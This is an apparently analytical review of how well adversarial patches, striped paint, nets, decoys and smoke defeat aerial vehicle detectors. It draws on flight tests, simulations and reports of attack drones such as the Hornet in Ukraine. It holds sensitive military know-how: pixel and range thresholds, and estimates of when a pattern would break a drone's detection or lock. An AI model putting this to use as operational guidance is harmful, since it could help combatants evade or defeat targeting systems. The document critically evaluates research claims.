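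Hartnett and colleagues used random scaling, the part of EOT that prepares a pattern for changes in size, for only one of their patches. They varied its size from half to double and saw no noticeable improvement. A width of 11 pixels is far outside that range. Scale is the most likely main cause of the failures, but it may not explain all of them, because the lower footage would have shown the patches larger.

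### Why the two flight tests disagree

The two experiments used prints of similar size on similar vehicles. Most of the difference lies in how the researchers prepared the patches.

| | Du and colleagues | Hartnett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images used to make the patch | The same street or car park, from the test height | Public satellite, aerial and drone images of other places |
| Size of the patch during optimisation | Matched to the planned print | Not matched to the print |
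| Random changes of size and colour | Yes | Size only, for one patch |
| Aim of the attack | Lower the car's objectness score | Increase the detector's total error |
| Camera height | 40 and 60 m | Mostly 122 m |
| Measure of success | Average fall in the score | Visible errors in the detector's output |

The difference in the last row also affects the results. If a patch lowered a car's score from 0.95 to 0.70, Du and colleagues would record a reduction of about a quarter, but Hartnett and colleagues, who looked for missed vehicles and false detections, would record no effect.

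Du and colleagues conclude that physical attacks are a "realistic threat" to detectors for aerial images. The side-street results support this for an attacker who has the detector, can photograph the site from the camera's position and knows how large the print will appear. The paper also extends the conclusion to satellites, which the results don't support. At 0.3 metres per pixel, the roof patch would be about 4 by 3 pixels, and a satellite would also see it through the whole depth of the atmosphere.

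Hartnett and colleagues conclude that the real-world threat "may be overstated". Their test supports this as a warning not to assume that an attack that works digitally will also work when printed. It also fairly represents an attacker who downloads a standard method and public images and cannot rehearse. In places they also state that, with current methods, adversarial examples pose no serious threat to overhead detectors. That claim is too strong, because they left out most of the standard preparation. They acknowledge this omission and say that other physical attacks might succeed.

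At any scale, a patch is worth using only if it works better than a net, a decoy or a plain cover. Neither experiment compared patches with these alternatives, which are cheap and need no access to the detector.

The most important case for a distant camera falls between these two. The attacker prepares a patch carefully for a range of heights, and the camera then films it from heights and angles the attacker did not choose. The closest evidence on this case comes from simulation.

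### Simulated flights at different heights

Shrestha and colleagues rendered vehicles in a virtual city, where they could set the camera's position exactly. They optimised their 2-metre decals on seven vehicles and tested them on three others, a box truck and two pickups, in 2,534 images. The camera's height ranged from 19 to 63 metres and its nadir angle from 0 to 70 degrees.

The most detailed results are for SegFormer-B0, a segmentation model the researchers had full access to. They counted a success when the model's outline of the vehicle matched the true outline well enough without the decal but not with it. The next table uses only images taken from almost directly overhead. The decal widths follow from the camera's focal length of 711 pixels.

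| Camera height | Images | Attack success rate | Width of decal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 68 | 69% | 47–75 pixels |
| 30–40 m | 55 | 18% | 36–47 pixels |
| 40–50 m | 60 | 7% | 28–36 pixels |
| 50–63 m | 55 | 4% | 23–28 pixels |

The decal lost nearly all its effect over a range of heights at which the model could still outline the vehicle. An ordinary decal of the same size had almost no effect at any height, so the vehicles in the lowest images were not simply easier for the model to miss.

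Shrestha and colleagues attribute the decline to the band limit, since a higher camera cannot resolve the finer parts of the design, but this is probably only part of the explanation. They blurred the decal during optimisation to suit a ground sample distance of 0.056 metres, which this camera reaches at about 40 metres. Between 30 and 40 metres, the camera could therefore resolve nearly all the detail the optimiser could use, but the success rate had already fallen to 18 per cent. The decal also covers fewer pixels as the camera rises, which may reduce its influence on the network even when the camera can resolve its detail.

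Success also fell with viewing angle. The next table combines all heights.

| Nadir angle | Images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10° | 357 | 29% |
| 10–20° | 217 | 23% |
| 20–30° | 192 | 17% |
| 30–40° | 394 | 7% |
| 40–50° | 328 | 4% |
| 50–60° | 228 | 1% |
| 60–70° | 80 | 0% |

These figures reflect both viewing geometry and the choice of views used for optimisation, because Shrestha and colleagues optimised the decal using only views within 8 degrees of nadir. By the cosine-cubed rule, a roof panel seen at 35 degrees keeps 55 per cent of its pixels. Raising an overhead camera by about a third removes as many, and the table of heights shows how much that can reduce the attack's success. Lost pixels could account for much of the decline, but a decal optimised over wider angles might have declined less. Time of day had a smaller effect, with success rates of 17 per cent in the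 morning, 12 at midday and 11 in the evening.

The choice of model mattered even more than height or angle. This table gives results for the decal made with printable colours, over all heights and angles. The gain is the difference from an ordinary decal of the same size, so it may differ from the other columns by a rounding error.

| Model | Task | Optimised decal | Ordinary decal | Gain in points |
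|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 | Segmentation | 76.8% | 17.3% | 59.6 |
| FCN-R50 | Segmentation | 19.3% | 1.2% | 18.1 |
| SegFormer-B0 | Segmentation | 12.7% | 0.1% | 12.7 |
| SegFormer-B2 | Segmentation | 1.7% | 0.0% | 1.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | Detection | 2.9% | 1.1% | 1.8 |
| RetinaNet | Detection | 5.1% | 3.4% | 1.7 |
| YOLOv8n | Detection | 4.1% | 3.7% | 0.5 |
| FCOS | Detection | 5.3% | 4.9% | 0.4 |

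The 60-point gain against DeepLabv3 is less impressive than it looks, because that model outlined only 27 per cent of the vehicles correctly to begin with. The largest gain against any detector was 2.6 points, from a second decal whose colours the printer could not fully reproduce. The optimised and ordinary decals performed almost alike at every height and angle against RetinaNet, the only detector used in the optimisation. The steep declines in the earlier tables therefore apply to one segmentation model, since there was hardly any effect on the detectors that could decline.

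Du and colleagues had much more success against a detector, but their patch had fewer limits on its appearance. Shrestha and colleagues required their decal to resemble an ordinary cargo marking in a few printable inks, which reduced the number of values the optimiser could adjust from 196,608 to 1,386. An unconstrained decal of the same size fooled SegFormer-B0 in 56 per cent of near-overhead views, compared with 22 per cent for a constrained one optimised for twice as many steps. An attacker who doesn't care how the roof looks could probably get better results than those in the table.

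### Printed decals on model vehicles

Shrestha and colleagues then printed a smaller version of the decal and put it on two die-cast model vehicles. As in the earlier scale-model tests, a camera close to the model reproduces the geometry of a more distant view of a real vehicle, but not the effects of the air, the drone's movement or the way full-size paint reflects sunlight.

They took 24 pairs of photographs, with and without the decal, and calculated the equivalent height of each from the model's known length. In 21 pairs the height was within the simulated range. RetinaNet found the vehicle in every photograph from those 21 pairs, with or without the decal.

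Zero successes in 21 trials do not prove that the true rate is zero. The usual upper bound is the rate at which 21 failures in a row would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 0.133

So the result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 13 per cent. This bound is too low, because it treats the 21 pairs as independent although they came from only seven camera poses. With seven independent trials, the bound would be 35 per cent.

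The test was probably too small to give a clear answer. In simulation, RetinaNet missed 5.1 per cent of vehicles with this decal. If the printed decal had worked as well, 21 independent trials would still have produced no misses about one time in three. Shrestha and colleagues compare their bound with a simulated rate of 12.1 per cent and conclude that they cannot tell whether the effect failed to transfer. They estimate that they would need around a hundred pairs to find out. They would have preferred to test segmentation, where the simulated effect was larger, but SegFormer-B0 outlined the model vehicle well enough in only 5 of the 24 photographs without a decal.

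One decal did succeed, lowering the score from 0.57 to 0.36 at an equivalent height below the simulated range. This result fits the simulated trend with height, but it comes from a single photograph. Shrestha and colleagues warn against citing the bound as a result for full-size vehicles outdoors.

### One experiment reported twice

Shrestha and colleagues cite two studies as independent support for their null result, one by Hartnett and colleagues and one by Woo and Lee. Woo and Lee's study should not count as a separate flight test. They describe printing patches and filming three cars from 40 and 60 metres, but the caption of their results table credits Du and colleagues. All 11 scores are identical to those in Du and colleagues' earlier study, as are the patch dimensions, the weight of the printing paper and the total numbers of frames (5,225 for the side street and 2,126 for the car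 park).

Du and colleagues present these measurements, which come from one set of videos, as evidence that patches work in the real world. Shrestha and colleagues cite the same measurements, through Woo and Lee, as evidence of a large gap between digital and physical results. Both readings have some basis, since the printed roof patches worked well in the street and the ground strips lost much of their digital advantage.

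In one of their new digital tests, Woo and Lee varied the weight of the smoothness penalty for the ground strips. The strips lowered objectness by 33 per cent without the penalty, by 81 per cent with a weight of 1, and by 47 per cent with a weight of 40, which left them almost uniform in colour. An overhead attack on small images therefore benefits from coarser patterns, until smoothing removes the design.

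### Finding the patch instead of the vehicle

A pattern that hides a vehicle from one detector may be easy for another to find. Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, tested this digitally. He pasted ten published patches, including those of Adhikari and colleagues, into satellite images and trained a detector to find the patches. Its F1 score, which combines missed objects and false alarms into one number, was 0.999 out of a perfect 1.

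He then made 24 new patches to hide cars, vans, trucks and buses in drone images taken from many heights and angles. Some were partly transparent, which he hoped would make them harder to notice. He trained a patch detector on ten of them and tested it on all 24.

| | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Vehicles without patches | 0.55 |
| Vehicles with patches, average | 0.38 |
| Patches, average | 0.68 |

The patches made vehicles harder to detect, but the patches were about 24 per cent easier to detect than unpatched vehicles. Larger and more opaque patches hid vehicles better but were also easier to detect. An operator could run a patch detector alongside the vehicle detector and treat every patch as a probable vehicle.

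The patch detector largely missed two black-and-white patches, with F1 scores of only 0.13 and 0.12, and the scores for the vehicles beneath them fell to 0.25 and 0.38. Van Etten suggests that these patches differed too much from the coloured ones in the training set. Colour can't be the whole reason, because two of the ten training patches were also listed as grey, and the detector easily found several other grey patches outside the training set. Training on a wider variety of patches might fix this, but an attacker could respond with a new design.

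Van Etten pasted his patches into the images digitally, so the patch detector was tested on patches without blur from the air or the lens. The loss of pixels at long range hinders a patch detector as well as the attacker. The detector is most useful where the pattern is still clear enough for the attack to work.

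## Consequences for long-range military sensing

Military cameras often work from much further away than the 40 to 120 metres of the full-size flight tests. Estimating the likely effect of adversarial patterns at those ranges requires combining the measured limits with each sensor's geometry.

Much depends on what the pattern's owner knows in advance about the camera's angle, its resolution and the detector that will process the images.

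| Camera | Angle | Resolution | Detector | First limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | Largely predictable from the orbit | Often published | Unknown, possibly several | Pixels on the pattern |
| High drone with a long lens | Any heading, many nadir angles | Changes with zoom | Unknown | Pixels during a wide search, then angle and detector |
| Ground camera at several kilometres | Nearly horizontal | Unknown lens, changing air | Unknown | Haze and turbulence |
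| Attack drone | Partly predictable near a road | Improves throughout the approach | Unknown unless someone recovers a drone | Pixels, until the last seconds |

### Cameras that stay at a distance

Satellites have the most predictable geometry. The orbits of commercial imaging satellites are public, so a vehicle's owner can calculate when one will pass and the approximate viewing angle. But a 2-metre roof panel covers only about 45 pixels at 0.3 metres per pixel, and about 30 at 30 degrees off nadir. The roof patches that Du and colleagues filmed may have worked with about as few pixels, but the researchers had tested them beforehand from the camera's position against the same detector.

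A satellite's owner can also store the image and search it again later, so the pattern has to fool every detector that anyone runs on the image, including models developed after the pattern was painted.

A high drone can put many more pixels on the panel. A drone flying at 2.5 kilometres and viewing a truck from a slant range of 5 kilometres has a nadir angle of 60 degrees. With the 1-degree lens from earlier examples, a roof panel spans 44 pixels in one direction and 22 in the other, and haze leaves about 44 per cent of its contrast when ground visibility is 10 kilometres. An optimised design could still work under these conditions, but achieving this is difficult for the truck's owner because a circling drone sees the truck from every heading and only the drone's own side knows which detector it uses.

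The drone also has to find the truck before it can zoom in. At a 10-degree field of view, a 7-metre truck spans 15 pixels and the panel only 4. If the detector can find the truck in this wider view, the panel's design is unlikely to prevent it. The operator then zooms in on a place already marked as suspicious.

A ground camera 5 kilometres away may have just as long a lens, but the light reaching it passes through the densest haze and the strongest turbulence. In the conditions used earlier, stripes that repeat every half metre keep about 8 per cent of their contrast, before any loss in the lens and sensor. The panel spans 44 pixels but can show only about four of these cycles across its width. The vehicle's outline loses contrast to the haze but hardly any to the turbulence. The camera also views the vehicle from the side or the end, with its wheels and windows visible, and full-coverage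 camouflage was weakest in such low views.

### A drone closing on a truck

An attack drone's camera has too few pixels on the pattern at first, but plenty by the end of the approach. For example, a drone with the wide camera described earlier, which has a focal length of 711 pixels, might fly straight at the side of a 7-metre truck at 30 metres per second. The truck carries a 2-metre panel that faces the camera.

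| Distance | Time to impact at 30 m/s | Time to impact at 200 km/h | Truck | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 16.7 s | 9.0 s | 10 pixels | 3 pixels |
| 250 m | 8.3 s | 4.5 s | 20 pixels | 6 pixels |
| 130 m | 4.3 s | 2.3 s | 38 pixels | 11 pixels |
| 71 m | 2.4 s | 1.3 s | 70 pixels | 20 pixels |

If the detector needs 20 pixels to find the truck and the panel needs 20 pixels to work, the truck is exposed from about 250 metres to about 70. The panel becomes effective 2.4 seconds before impact. The 20-pixel figure is illustrative. A detector may need more pixels against a cluttered background, and a panel optimised for small sizes may work with fewer.

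The faster column is closer to one current weapon, the Hornet, a US-made attack drone that Ukraine uses against supply trucks far behind the front. It can strike at 200 kilometres per hour, according to a France 24 report carried by Modern Ghana, *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026). Militarnyi's *American Hornet* describes two daytime cameras, one facing forward and one down, and gives an average target acquisition distance of 300 to 500 metres.

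A longer lens increases both distances but keeps their ratio at two-sevenths. If a Hornet acquires the truck at 300 to 500 metres and the same pixel count applies to both, the panel starts to work at 86 to 143 metres. At full speed, the Hornet is then 1.5 to 2.6 seconds from impact.

Full-coverage camouflage removes this delay because it is as large as the truck. When the truck's side is 20 pixels long, the pattern covers about 170 pixels, compared with 33 for the panel. It also replaces most of the paint the detector would otherwise recognise. The design must still be coarse. Each pixel then covers 35 centimetres of the truck, so a light block and a dark block must together be at least 70 centimetres wide for the camera to record them properly.

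### Preventing detection and breaking a lock

Hiding a truck from a searching drone is a different task from escaping a drone that has already selected it, because a search can fail just because detection is delayed. For example, if a drone flies parallel to a road at a distance of 150 metres, a pattern that cuts the detection range from 250 metres to 100 metres hides a truck on the road, although it would fail against a drone that came within 100 metres.

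A 2-metre panel becomes clear to the drone's camera once the drone has a target, but by then the pattern can achieve little. A truck travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers 33 metres in 2.4 seconds, so if the drone loses its lock, the truck could escape by braking or turning. A parked truck gains nothing from the lost lock if the drone keeps flying towards the last known position.

The software may also stop classifying the target once an operator has selected it. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), a US research organisation, reports that Russian developers say their Tyuvik drone can strike by itself after an operator has chosen the target. The broadcaster RFE/RL reports a similar sequence for the Hornet, in which an operator selects an object that AI may have flagged and the drone then dives at it. A tracker can follow the object by matching its appearance from frame to frame,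 without classifying it. A pattern optimised to lower a truck's detection score will not necessarily disrupt this matching, and bold markings may even make it easier.

### Repeated looks

Camera systems rarely rely on a single image, so a pattern that works in one frame may still fail over a whole track. Suppose a pattern hides a truck in 90 per cent of frames, and a drone analyses 24 frames in the last 2.4 seconds. If the frames were independent, the chance of hiding the truck in all of them would be 0.9²⁴, or about 8 per cent.

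Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so they are far from independent. If a pattern with a 90 per cent single-frame success rate either works or fails for a whole approach, its chance of working throughout an approach is 90 per cent. But if the pattern has the same single-frame rate because it always fails during a short stretch of every approach, that chance is zero. Cheng and colleagues' patch had weak ranges at 5 and 9 metres, and a person walking towards the camera would pass through both.

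Many tracking systems report a target only after several detections, to reduce false alarms. Suppose a system needs three detections in five frames, and the pattern hides the truck in 70 per cent of frames.

| Frames | Chance of a report from one group | Chance of a report from five groups |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 16% | 59% |
| All alike within an approach | 30% | 30% |

Multiplying single-frame rates therefore makes the pattern look too strong over one group and too weak over five. A useful test would count complete approaches or passes and report how many ended with the vehicle undetected.

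Repeated images are also correlated in different ways depending on the sensor. A hovering drone records the same view many times, while a circling drone sees the target from new headings, and the pattern may fail at some of them. Satellite passes are hours or days apart, so the sun and weather change, but the pattern and detector stay the same. One detection of a parked aircraft may be enough, because the operator then knows where to look on the next pass.

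### Striped trucks in Ukraine

In late May 2026, photographs of Russian military trucks with bold stripes began to circulate on social media. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes two designs on Ural and KAMAZ trucks, one with roughly straight zebra stripes and one with swirling, leaf-like shapes. Both cover most outer surfaces, including the wheels and tyres, which simulated full-coverage camouflage usually leaves bare. Newdick presumes the aim is to avoid detection while a drone searches by itself, rather than to save a truck in the final seconds of an attack.

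Experts who spoke to RFE/RL consider the idea plausible. Geert De Cubber of the Belgian military academy said that the stripes would affect a detector if its training images contained nothing like them. He added that military developers deliberately keep their systems narrow, so that a detector for military buses doesn't also pick out school buses. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin expects any one design to work only briefly, because the drone's developers can retrain on striped trucks, and the Russians can then change the paint.

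This mechanism differs from that of an optimised pattern. The stripes do not exploit a calculated weakness in a particular detector, and nobody is known to have optimised them. The people who paint them need no access to the detector's model and do not rely on an attack transferring from another model. Because the stripes do not rely on optimisation, their success or failure would not test expectation over transformation.

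The stripes are still subject to the resolution limits. If each is 30 centimetres wide, it fills one pixel of the wide camera at 213 metres. Much beyond that, the camera blends the light and dark stripes into an intermediate shade. Even then, white stripes could weaken the colour cue for a detector. De Cubber's interviewers at RFE/RL name forest green as an obvious cue, and Ukrainian drones search for targets on roads that military trucks share with civilian traffic.

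Evidence of an actual effect is missing. The published statements are opinions or claims:

- Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, said that the paint would not prevent strikes in any way, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026). He spoke on 3 June, only days after the first photographs, and had an obvious reason to play the paint down.
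- A Russian military blogger also doubted that the paint would affect modern algorithms, in a France 24 report that appears as Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026). Doubt from the side that uses the paint is somewhat more persuasive, but he offered no data and said that only combat would tell.
- The Russian channel Two Majors reported that Perplexity, Gemini and Grok all recognised a striped truck and noticed the camouflage, according to the Belarusian news site Charter97 (2026). These are large general-purpose systems. A small detector on a drone, looking at a truck 20 pixels long, could perform quite differently.
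- A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence innovation programme, told RFE/RL that both sides keep adapting, and declined to give specifics.

A defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in the three months to early September, and that most of their strikes relied on AI guidance. Ukraine evidently still found the guidance useful after the stripes appeared. But the figures do not separate striped from plain trucks, so they do not show whether the stripes had any effect. A proper comparison would require filming both kinds of truck at the same distances and in the same light, then running the same detector on the footage.

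The amount of work needed for retraining is also uncertain. Humphreys speaks of thousands of images of painted vehicles, but developers may not need to photograph them all. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes a method for repainting vehicles in existing photographs while preserving their shape. The method is designed to attack detectors, but a developer could use similar software to add stripes to ordinary training images. Branka Marijan of the research institute Project Ploughshares warned in the France 24 report that with too much of this training, a drone might flag similar markings on a civilian vehicle or a building.

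People can see the stripes easily, so the paint offers the least protection where an operator watches the video. Newdick adds that developers could train a drone to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield resembles them. He and Marijan also say the paint may not affect infrared cameras.

The US Air Force introduced a newer scheme, its "Reaper" camouflage, in December 2026 to mimic enemy forces and make fighter pilots think more critically in training, as Fletcher (2026) reports in *US Air Force debuts 'Reaper' camo to mimic enemy forces*. Because its stated purpose concerns human pilots, the scheme is not evidence about drones.

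### Nets, decoys and smoke

An optimised pattern works only if its design reaches the detector intact, so distance and blur weaken it. A camouflage net works by making the vehicle resemble its surroundings, and distance and blur help it by removing the small differences that would reveal the vehicle. Using a net also requires no knowledge of the detector's internal workings.

Concealment gives less advantage at close range. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) tests detectors on photographs of military vehicles under branches, ordinary nets and multispectral covers, which also make vehicles harder to detect outside the visible spectrum. Most of the photographs are close-ups taken from the ground, and the vehicles generally remain clearly visible. The main difficulty is telling similar types apart, such as one tracked gun from another. Confusion between types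 may do little to protect a vehicle from a drone that will attack any armoured vehicle.

Vitoul, Ivan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Experimental Evaluation of Camouflage Effectiveness Against Ground-Based Surveillance* that image-recognition algorithms can help defeat traditional camouflage techniques that have not been adapted to them. Nets are also awkward on moving trucks, whereas paint stays in place at any speed.

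Wise and Plested (2022) argue in *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets* that traditional camouflage is impractical for aircraft and other large mobile equipment. They propose patches whose colours stay close to those of the surface beneath. They tested the patches digitally on five photographs of aircraft, with a separate patch for each. The table gives Faster R-CNN's mean average precision for aircraft.

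| Patch | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Plain white | 69% |
| Plain black | 70% |
| Optimised, no limit on visibility | 7% |
| Optimised to blend in | 7% |

The plain patches show that most of the drop came from the design. But the attackers knew the exact photograph and the detector, and during optimisation they cropped the images so that the patch filled 20 to 30 per cent of each. A patch that blends into one photograph may also stand out when the light changes. The experiment supports the claim that an effective patch can be less conspicuous, but it does not establish that such a patch would protect an aircraft better than a net or a shelter.

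Some designers try to combine adversarial patterns with conventional camouflage. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) builds patterns from flat-coloured cells in a limited palette, so that they resemble existing military camouflage and are easier to produce with real pigments. In a Voronoi diagram, each cell contains the points closer to its own centre than to any other. Larger cells would remain resolvable at longer range. If the adversarial effect disappears with distance, such a pattern could still serve as ordinary camouflage, unlike a brightly coloured patch.

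Decoys benefit from poor resolution because they only have to reproduce the features that the camera can record. RFE/RL reports that Russia has painted outlines of aircraft and submarines on its bases to attract missiles. A flat outline may be enough when viewed from directly above, but it has no height when viewed from the side, and it never casts a shadow that moves with the sun.

Smoke depends least on the viewing conditions. It removes contrast as haze does, so smoke that leaves 2 per cent of a truck's contrast hides both the truck and its pattern, from any angle and from almost any visible-light detector. But it lasts only minutes, drifts with the wind and reveals that something is there. The crew also needs warning, and in the example of the closing drone they would have about eight seconds from when the truck appears 20 pixels long, or less than five if the drone were as fast as the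 Hornet.

### When the limits favour the pattern

The pixel limit is less restrictive for large targets. At 0.3 metres per pixel, a ship 150 metres long and 20 metres wide covers about 500 by 67 pixels. The superpixel patches of Bagley and colleagues needed to be about 32 blocks across to be effective against people. At one pixel per block in a satellite image, a similar pattern would have to be nearly 10 metres wide, which is impossible on a truck but feasible on a ship's deck.

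In 2023, photographs showed tyres on the wings of Russian air force bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that tyres on the wings make it difficult for many computer vision models to identify a plane. She gave no figures, and the tyres were not an optimised pattern, but her remark suggests that coarse changes to a large target can make it harder to identify from above.

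Known satellite orbits help most with targets such as parked aircraft. The owner can choose the aircraft's heading, calculate the satellite's viewing angle and the sun's position, and optimise the pattern for a narrow set of views. A large fleet of satellites weakens this advantage by adding passes at other angles and times.

The approach route can help a truck's owner in the same way. A drone that follows a road at low height and attacks from behind sees a rear end about 2.5 metres wide, and a 2-metre panel fills most of it. With the wide camera, the truck's rear reaches 20 pixels at 89 metres and the panel reaches 20 pixels at 71 metres, only 0.6 seconds later. The gap is longer again if the drone dives from above or turns in from the side.

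Unlike a satellite or a ground camera, the attack drone also carries its detector into enemy territory. With thousands of Hornets in use, Russian troops have probably recovered some that failed to explode. If they could extract a working copy of the model, they could optimise a pattern directly against it, at least until the next software update.

Better sensors resolve the pattern as well as the target. If a satellite could record 0.1 metres per pixel instead of 0.3, the truck panel would span 20 pixels instead of 7. From 500 kilometres up, that resolution would require a telescope about 3.4 metres across, although a lower orbit would allow a smaller one. Longer lenses and larger apertures are easier to obtain for drones and ground cameras.

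However, the defender can use software to shrink a sharp image until the truck is only just large enough to detect, and run the detector on both the original and the shrunken version. When the truck is 20 pixels long, the panel is back to 6 pixels. Full-coverage camouflage in large blocks would survive shrinking better, and in cluttered scenes the detector might not find the truck in the shrunken image.
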